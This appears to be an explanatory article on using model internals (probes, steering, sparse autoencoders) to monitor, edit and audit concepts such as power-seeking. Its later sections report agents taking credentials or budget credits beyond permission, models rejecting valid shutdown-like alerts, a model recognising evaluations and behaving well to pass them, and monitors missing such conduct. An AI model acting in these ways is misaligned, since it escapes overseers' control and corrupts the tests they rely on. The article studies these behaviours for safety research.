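# Why a Model's Internal Representations Matter for Safety: Monitoring, Editing and Auditing Concepts Such as Power-Seeking

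## How a model represents a concept

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers from the text. Some patterns in these numbers vary with concepts a person would recognise, such as whether a statement is true, whether a passage is about gaining power over others, or whether a situation looks like a test. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do, can measure these patterns, alter them, and search for ones they did not expect.

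Internal representations have three proposed safety uses. Monitoring means scoring a known concept while a model is in use, so that a high score raises an alarm. Editing means changing the internal numbers, or the weights that produce them, to change the model's behaviour. Auditing means investigating a whole model for undesirable goals, including ones nobody named beforehand. Power-seeking is a concern in all three. A model seeks power when it acquires or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its task and the people it acts for allow.

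Researchers have not settled whether these uses work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, addresses the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" Much of the answer depends on what it takes for a pattern of numbers to represent power, or anything else.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). In the prompt "New Orleans is in", for example, attention lets the vector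 for "in" pick up information from the words before it. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, which here should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Activations have thousands of entries, and anyone with the model's weights can read all of them, overwrite some, and rerun the rest of the computation to see what changes.

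Most methods for finding concepts in activations assume the linear representation hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes as the idea that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. An activation is a point in that space, and how far it lies along a concept's direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present. Under the related superposition hypothesis, a model could represent more concepts than an activation has entries by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the angles are not exact, the strong presence of one concept slightly changes the measurement of another.

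These are hypotheses. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model might separate true from false statements in many ways that do not show up as a simple difference at one layer.

### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

Suppose activations had only two entries. A researcher records a model's activations on two similar sets of prompts, one with a concept present, such as gaining power, and one without it. The mean activation is (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing that vector by its length gives (1, 0). The simplest method, the difference of means, takes this result as the concept's direction. The second entry carries something else that both sets share.

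A new prompt produces the activation (2.6, 0.4). Its score is its dot product with the direction, 2.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.6. A researcher who sets the threshold at 2, halfway between the two means, would count the concept as present. A small classifier like this, which takes activations as input and outputs a score for a concept, is called a probe.

Another method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use it by default. They place each text in a template that ends with a prompt for the amount of the concept in the text, and they record the activation at the last token, just before the model's prediction. They then compute the differences between pairs of activations and take the first principal component of those differences. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically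 enough.

For a behaviour such as honesty, Zou and colleagues run the same text under two opposed instructions and flip the sign of every second difference. Without the flip, the differences in the two-entry example would all cluster around (2, 0), and the variation within that cluster would be noise. With the flip, they cluster around (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so they vary most along the first axis. The method can then return either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), because the calculation does not determine which end means "more". In their experiments on truthfulness, they used 25 or fewer examples to set the sign and choose the layer.

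Logistic regression, the third recipe, needs labels. It finds weights w and an offset b such that w·x + b, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, best matches the labels. The weights then serve as the direction. Because they are fitted only to separate the two sets of prompts, this direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the means are 2 apart and differ only along the first axis, and that within each set the two entries tend to rise and fall together, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.5. Subtracting half of the second entry from the first keeps the means 2 apart but cuts the variance from 1 to 0.75. With bell-shaped scatter and enough data, logistic regression therefore gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.5).

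### Measuring a probe, and changing an activation

For example, three new prompts with the concept might score 4.6, 2.6 and 1.8, and three without it might score 1.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The prompt with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one prompt from each group. This share, 8/9 or about 0.89, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

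An alarm also needs a threshold, which the AUROC does not provide. With the threshold at 2, the probe misses one of the three prompts with the concept and raises no false alarms. At 1.5, it catches all three but also flags one of the three harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged, here one in three, is the false positive rate. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms over a million harmless requests.

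The same direction allows two interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Steering (2.6, 0.4) by −2 moves it to (0.6, 0.4), and the later layers compute from the new activation. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which leaves (0, 0.4). In the example, prompts without the concept average 1 on that axis, so ablation does not reproduce what the model would typically compute if the concept were absent. The ablated value of 0 is further from that average than the steered value of 0.6. If a model's output becomes incoherent after ablation, the unfamiliar activation may be the cause.

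### Features found without labels

All of these recipes start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder starts from activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a weighted sum of directions drawn from a large stock:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and the non-negative weight fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus λ times the sum of the feature activities, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The second term is a penalty that pushes most activities to zero, so that a few features account for each activation.

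If the stock of features includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), they can rebuild the activation (2.6, 0.4) exactly, using 2.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second, for a penalty of 3.0λ. A single feature pointing in the direction of (2.6, 0.4) would also rebuild it, with an activity of 2.63 and a penalty of 2.63λ. If that combination is common in the training data, giving it its own feature lowers the penalty. The method therefore finds a set of features that rebuilds activations with a low penalty, and these may not match the concepts a person would list.

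Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model released in 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2 per cent of the features in the smallest autoencoder never activated, compared with 65 per cent in the largest, where only about 12 million features activated at least once.

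Researchers name a feature after finding it. They read the texts on which it is most active, propose a description, and check how well it fits. In this study another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated the fit on a scale from 0 to 3. The team found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, as well as for deception and power-seeking. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of the deception and power-seeking features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Barez and colleagues list further weaknesses of the method: duplicate features, features that split a concept or absorb part of another, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

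### Whether the information is there

Machine learning researchers call almost any intermediate activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use stricter criteria, which Harding (2023) turned into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Her three criteria are that the activations carry information about a property, that the model uses this information to perform its task, and that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe supports only the first criterion.

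Information here means the mutual information between a property Z and an activation h, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of all prompts contain the concept, H(Z) is one bit. If h is always enough to tell whether a prompt contains the concept, H(Z | h) is zero and the mutual information is one bit. A probe that predicts Z well from h gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

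A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model's representations than it seems, because the probe is trained on labelled data and may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this problem on ELMo, an early language model, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

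| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look the same on accuracy alone, but the control task shows that the large one could have memorised nearly everything. This is a reason to prefer linear or very small probes when the aim is to learn about the model. The control task can also change how layers compare. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

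*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the random task is unlike language, because it gives each word one fixed label, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. Later work has adapted controls to test for specific shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. They could use the state's position in the chain as a shortcut, since transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

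Controls of this kind catch memorisation, but not a probe that has learned the wrong property because it happens to coincide with the right one in the training data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. The original data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is roughly chance.

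They base two of their four standards for a belief-like representation on failures like this one. Besides accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer, they ask for coherence and uniformity, both of which come in degrees. Coherence means that rephrasing or negating a sentence changes the reading as logic requires, and uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth seems to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

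### Whether the model uses it, and whether it is right

An activation can carry information that doesn't affect anything. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Only the information about the streets affects a traveller's route. The paper sets out four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature of the world, and leaves open whether they are also necessary. One condition is that the state helps cause robust behaviour related to that feature. The behaviour doesn't have to be successful, because a traveller who holds the map the wrong way round will reliably go astray even though the map still represents the streets.

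Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard, use, is a similar requirement, and Harding proposes a way to test it. The researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the model does its task worse. Both of the first two steps are difficult. In the worked example, ablation empties the first entry, but if the second entry held a fainter copy of the concept, later layers could still read it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the concept. Conversely, an intervention aimed at whether a noun is singular or plural might also scramble the sentence's grammatical structure, and the researcher could mistake the resulting damage for proof that the model used number. Harding therefore proposes training several probes for each property, then checking that all the probes for the target property detect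 it less strongly and that the readings for the other properties have not changed.

Harding's third criterion, error, matters because people often want to explain a model's failures. She imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding would shift the activation towards "noun" and change nothing else. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

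The test also helps to separate a model's mistakes from a researcher's. Suppose a model wrongly refused a harmless request to reset a forgotten password, and the request's activation was (2.6, 0.4). A researcher moves the activation to (1, 0.4), since 1 is the usual score for prompts without the concept. If the model then helps, it had represented the request as a bid for power. If it still refuses, the high score may be due more to the probe than to the model.

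### Four tests and the utility experiment

Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a direction into four kinds of experiment. Correlation experiments test whether the probe's score predicts the concept on new data, preferably data unlike the training set. In manipulation, the researcher steers along the direction, for example by moving (2.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4), and checks whether the output changes as expected. In termination, the researcher removes the component, leaving (0, 0.4), and measures how far performance drops, to test whether the model needs it. In recovery, the researcher removes the concept completely, puts the 2.6 back, and checks whether performance returns, to test whether the component is enough. The last three give evidence about whether the model uses the direction. None of them tests for misrepresentation, because that requires knowing the right answer and moving the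 activation towards it.

They ran three of the four on the concept of utility, roughly how desirable a situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other, and compared directions computed in five ways: the difference of means, the first principal component, logistic regression, the difference between the centres of two clusters found without labels, and the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". In the same paper, they also extracted directions for morality and power.

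To test correlation, the researchers checked whether each direction could be used to identify the better scenario. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. To test termination, they projected the direction out and measured how much accuracy fell.

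Logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did well on classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The principal component and the cluster method had clear effects in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

The experiment tested one concept in one fairly small model. It also used sentiment as a loose proxy for utility, so a direction that only made the prose more cheerful would have passed the steering test. The failure of logistic regression is harder to attribute to this proxy, since its direction barely changed even the sentiment score.

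The two-entry example suggests a possible reason. There, logistic regression gave the direction (1, −0.5), in which the −0.5 only cancels noise that the two entries share. This makes the direction better for reading the concept, but adding it to an activation partly wastes the push, because it also shifts the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. With thousands of entries, most of a direction's length could come from entries that only cancel noise, and adding the direction to an activation would then hardly move the concept. A developer may therefore need two directions from the same set of labelled prompts, one for monitoring the concept and one for editing it.

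## What counts as representing power-seeking

To find a direction for power-seeking, a researcher needs prompts with and without power-seeking, and a definition to sort them by. Published definitions differ even on ordinary cases, such as whether an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) is seeking power or only doing its job when it asks its employer for administrator rights.

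### Definitions of power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. Bad behaviour alone does not qualify. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system running an electrical grid misbehaves without trying to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computing resources to plan the supply better, or if it resisted human efforts to remove its influence over the grid. Carlsmith suggests "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name.

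Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of keeping options open into a formula. Their agent moves between states and receives a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards for every step of delay. V\*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, given the reward function R. The power of a state is an average over many possible reward functions, which come from a probability distribution D:

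POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average reward per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there. The discount factors then cancel, and POWER is the expected value of the highest of the n rewards. With one state available, this is 0.5. With three, the probability that all the rewards are below x is x³, so the expected highest reward is the area under 1 − x³ between 0 and 1, which is 0.75.

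By this definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Suppose one door leads to shutdown and another to a room from which the agent can reach three other final states. If each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, the second door is the better choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

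The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and the paper leaves its extension to trained systems for future work. The measure also depends on the goal distribution D. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. The formula also doesn't include whether an action was permitted. A robot that recharges its battery when instructed to seeks power in this sense, because it can do more with a full battery than with an empty one.

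Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about goals, letting agents rank final outcomes in any way. He defines power as the ability to influence how probable those outcomes are. In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the more powerful position. Survival and free information both fit this pattern, because an agent that has them can still act as though it did not.

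Most real choices open some options and close others, and here Tarsney has a negative result. No ranking of all positions by power can tell us which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others | Raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving 1/6 for each of the others |
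| Value to an agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the rest equally | 1 | 5/6 |
| Value to an agent that wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers position A, and one that is hard to please prefers position B. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts its choice. The exception is near-absolute power, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This matters for probes because their training data often consists of scenarios that people have ranked by power. A coup against a village council is easy to rank, but ranking a larger budget against a more senior title partly reflects what the ranker thinks power is for.

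### Power as an end and as a means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The formal results are about instrumental goals. They suggest that agents with many different final goals would find power useful, even if they don't value it for its own sake.

Researchers disagree about how far this supports worries about AI. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and he allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, arguing that the existing theorems fail to establish a claim strong enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity.

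Studies of model behaviour use the instrumental sense and add a limit that the formulas lack. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) counts attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination as power-seeking when they exceed what the assigned task needs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes power-seeking as efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend, as a sub-goal that serves the assigned objective. The limit makes the idea useful for safety, since nearly every useful agent has to acquire some access.

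The distinction also affects what a researcher should expect to find inside a model. If power were a model's final goal, a representation of that goal might be active across unrelated tasks, and the model would take extra access even when the access was useless. If power were only a means to another goal, the researcher might find no such representation until the model met an obstacle that extra access would remove.

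### Four readings of a high score

Suppose that a probe for power-seeking gives a high score. The activation might represent any of four things:

- the topic of the text, such as a history of military coups
- a judgement about an option, for example that taking it would give someone more control
- an expectation about a character, for example that this person will try to seize control
- a goal that is guiding the model's own action

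Only the last could amount to power-seeking by the model. The third is easy to confuse with it, because a chat model writes the part of an assistant and may represent what that assistant will do next much as it represents what a character in a novel will do. Four cases show how the readings differ.

| Case | Topic | Judgement | Expectation | Goal of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a coup scene | Yes | Yes | Yes, about the general | No |
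| An agent properly asks for administrator rights | Partly | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, within its limits |
| An agent takes extra credentials to finish a task | Perhaps not | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, as a means |
| A user asks a model about itself | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Unknown |

To write a convincing scene about a coup, a model has to keep track of who controls the army, which moves would give the general control of the capital, and what he is likely to do next. A model that writes better would probably represent all three more clearly. But the model's own aim is to finish the scene, so a monitor that responds to these representations would raise false alarms when a model writes political thrillers.

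The request for administrator rights is a harder case. An agent might need to install a security update, lack the rights, and ask the person responsible to grant them. Gaining access is one of its goals, so even a perfect probe for "this model is trying to gain access" would give a high score. The request is harmless because the agent goes through the proper channel and asks for no more than the job needs. A probe for power-seeking would have to detect whether the model represents itself as going beyond what it is allowed to do, which is a more complicated property than power.

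In the third case, an agent has to finish a backup before a deadline. Its account cannot read one of the folders, so it uses a colleague's password it found in a configuration file. This is power-seeking as a means, and it is the case a developer most wants to catch. But the text is about backups and error messages, and the model may represent the password only as a fix for an error, not as a gain in power. The behaviour would then be power-seeking even though no representation of power-seeking caused it, and a probe that had learned the concept from stories about ambitious people could miss it.

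When a user asks a model how it feels, there is no action to check a reading of its internal representations against. An active representation of dangerous AI could come from the many stories about AI in the training data, from the model's expectation about how an AI character talks, or from a goal the model has.

Better-chosen prompts can separate some of these readings. A researcher can keep the coup scene but have the general resign, which leaves the topic roughly the same but changes the expectation. The researcher can also write two prompts in which an agent gets the same password, one with the password owner's permission and one without. If the probe's score is the same for both, the probe is not tracking permission.

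### Power directions from ranked scenarios

Zou and colleagues extracted directions for power in two ways, which correspond to different readings. For power as a concept, they used an existing dataset of short scenarios. Annotators had ranked groups of these scenarios by the amount of power involved and marked which of ten kinds of power each scenario contained: coercive, reward, legitimate, referent, expert, informational, economic, political, military and personal. The researchers used their usual template for concepts to extract a direction for each kind, and pairs of scenarios far apart in the ranking gave directions that generalised better.

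The result was the least accurate of five concepts they report, though each concept had its own dataset:

| Concept | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Power | 72.5 |
| Utility | 81.0 |
| Morality | 85.0 |
| Risk | 90.7 |
| Probability | 92.6 |

The low figure could be due partly to the labels, since positions are hard to rank by power. The dataset also counts quite different things as power, such as the authority of an expert and that of a gunman.

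A direction extracted this way is about a scenario, so it fits the first two readings. Zou and colleagues recommend it for monitoring a model's judgements about situations that involve power. For the model's own inclination to seek power, they got better results with a different template. They told the model to pretend to be either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one and to say what it wanted to do, then supplied the scenario as its reply. The reply has the same words in both cases, so the two activations differ because of the role the model is playing, which removes much of the effect of topic.

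The second template is closer to the model's own behaviour, but the model is still playing a role on instruction, so the direction may represent the character it has been told to play, which is the third reading. The wording also pairs power-seeking with ambition and power-aversion with docility, so a direction that only separated assertive from timid speech could do well on these prompts.

Zou and colleagues built indicators for power-seeking and immorality and ran them on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model without the usual refusals. Both indicators activated where the model considered threatening or harming children with a firearm to get money. The immorality indicator also activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent, "if one exists". Similarly,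 their dishonesty indicator responded when the model was speculating about the consequences of lying, as well as when it lied.

This is a smaller version of the problem with the coup scene, and including harmless uses of guns in the contrasting prompts might have reduced it. The demonstration covers a handful of outputs and gives no false positive rate, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

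### Treacherous turns in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing contrasting prompts, but its features raise the same question of interpretation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for coups and treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, influence and manipulation, secrecy, and self-improving AI.

The phrase "treacherous turn" comes from discussions of AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. The texts that most activated that feature are more mundane, such as those about a company that changes its plans once an acquisition is complete, a prosecutor who could break a promise after a confession, and a website that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market. The texts for the biding time feature are mostly about revenge and armies that are not yet ready. A model needs concepts like these to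 understand fiction and business news, and Templeton and colleagues say we should expect training on varied text to produce them.

The features can also affect behaviour. When the researchers fixed the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activity, the model used its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The experiment forced the feature far outside its normal range, though, and does not show whether the feature is active when the model keeps a secret without intervention.

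In another experiment, they asked the model about itself, with questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?" They looked for the features that were most active across these questions and discarded those also active for a question about the weather. One remaining feature represented AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. Others represented being trapped or confined, ghosts and souls, employees doing a service job, and people who answer "I'm fine" without meaning it.

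Templeton and colleagues warn that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals, and that they do not know how the model uses these features. It might use the feature for dangerous AI in answering that its training has made it harmless, just as it might use features for emotions in answering that it has none. This ambiguity is hard to avoid because the filter removes what is common to all questions, including ones about the weather, and leaves anything connected specifically with the subject of AI.

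They add that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. They are more interested in when such features become active than in whether the features exist. For example, they suggest studying a model trained to behave badly under particular conditions.

### How often models seek power

Behavioural tests don't require reading a model's activations, but they still need a definition of power-seeking. In the study by Azarm and colleagues, seven models worked as system administrators on an isolated Linux machine. One task was to create a user who could only read the system logs. An agent that also gave itself unrestricted, passwordless access would count as seeking power, but one that raised its own privileges because the task required it would not.

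Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and the stated reasoning and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 per cent. Human checkers confirmed 40 of these and rejected 11. They also checked a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks and found them all harmless. The study assumes that the rest were harmless too, so the true rate could be higher.

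After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accounted for more than half of the total. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate may reflect confusion, because it could see a list of upcoming tasks and often started the next one without instructions, guessing from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues think that counting such hallucinations separately would have lowered its score. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests did not raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks under the threat alone, compared with 2 per cent in the baseline condition.

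The power-seeking rate also depends on which behaviours the study counts. The researchers sometimes sent a security alert, with a valid code, that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, usually as suspected manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The study scores these refusals as resistance to goal modification and leaves them out of the power-seeking rate, although its definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. Including them would make the rate far higher.

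*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used the final state of the computer to determine whether an agent had taken a shortcut, so most of the scoring needed no judge. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and it could take credits from another team without the approval required by policy. Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

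The researchers varied one circumstance at a time, which gives some evidence about why models do this:

| Change in circumstances | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut allowed | +6.2 |
| Policy vague | +4.8 |
| Stakes critical | 0.0 |
| Shortcut allowed but no longer useful, compared with allowed and useful | −7.6 |

The last row bears on whether models seek access as an end or as a means. When the shortcut was allowed but useless, models took it about once in 210 attempts. We would expect this if they acquire access to get something done, and it is evidence against a general tendency to seek access in these models. An audit of the transcripts also supports this reading. In 74 of the 83 cases where the audit confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task, the agent had tried the official route first.

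If the definition depends on whether the model had permission, cases where policy allowed the shortcut should not count. The reported differences imply that about 18 of the 86 cases were of this kind. Excluding both conditions that allowed the shortcut leaves 68 cases in 1,260 attempts, or 5.4 per cent, so the overall rate barely changes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also stress that their label describes an action, not its cause. Some of their tasks involve acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, while others involve only related kinds of rule-breaking.

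Huang and colleagues do attribute motives to models, but they infer them from behaviour. They measured five misaligned motives in 13 models: power-seeking, self-preservation, curiosity, sycophancy and a bias in favour of AI. They then multiplied each model's score for motives by its scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitors. Across models, this product correlated at 0.84 with the rate of failures in simulated scenarios. Because the product combines so many measurements, the correlation does not show that power-seeking alone predicts failures.

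All these figures come from artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that would enable power-seeking, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. None of the studies gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour in real use, and they covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier.

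Power-seeking is harder to detect reliably when it is rare. In the system administration study, 40 of 2,800 tasks involved confirmed power-seeking. A probe that caught all 40 and had a false positive rate of 1 per cent would also flag about 28 of the 2,760 harmless tasks, so about four in ten alarms would be false.

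## The argument for looking inside a model

Reading activations takes access to the model and a good deal of expert work. It is worth the trouble only if developers learn something from it that they couldn't learn by watching what the model does, or can change something they otherwise couldn't. The argument that they can has five premises:

1. A model's behaviour on tests leaves its goals undetermined.
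2. A model that pursues power represents this in a form researchers can find.
3. That representation helps to produce the power-seeking act.
4. Using the representation achieves more than methods that work only with text.
5. The representation stays informative in new situations and after further training.

Monitoring, editing and auditing depend on these premises to different degrees. A monitor could raise useful alarms from a signal that accompanies power-seeking without causing it, but editing works only if the representation helps cause the behaviour. An audit needs a strong version of premise 2, because the auditor may not know which concept to look for.

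Two of the premises, that the representation drives the act and that using it works better than text-based methods, need to be tested by experiment. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older sceptical essay, disputes the latter, arguing that anything one might do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The other three premises depend more on reasoning, and the case for the first of these is the simplest.

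### Two models that pass every test

Imagine two models that work as system administrators. The compliant model does only what its instructions allow. The opportunistic model aims to get and keep as much access as it can, but takes extra access only when it expects to get away with it. On every test, both models finish the task and leave the permissions unchanged.

A passed test helps distinguish a compliant model from an opportunistic one only if the two had different chances of passing. Suppose a developer initially puts the odds that its model is compliant at 99 to 1. If both kinds of model are certain to pass, the odds after 500 clean tests are still 99 to 1. If the opportunistic model fails one test in a hundred, its chance of passing all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and the odds rise to roughly 15,000 to 1. Clean tests therefore help rule out an opportunistic model only if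 it sometimes mistakes a test for real use.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares looking for deceit by talking to a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. You can learn something from how they answer, but you can't rely on it.

Better tests would still leave some behaviour untested. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which a model could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely test a model in these contexts, because a model that failed the test would have succeeded in going rogue. They have to infer what it will do there from what it does when misbehaviour would fail.

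Something like the opportunistic model's caution has already made a real evaluation unreliable. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the rate could be higher without any such awareness. But subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, and some of the 8 per cent may come from that.

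A model also does not always write down that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Their method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the description is true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the first copy can hallucinate the thoughts a developer wants to monitor. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their cases with other methods.

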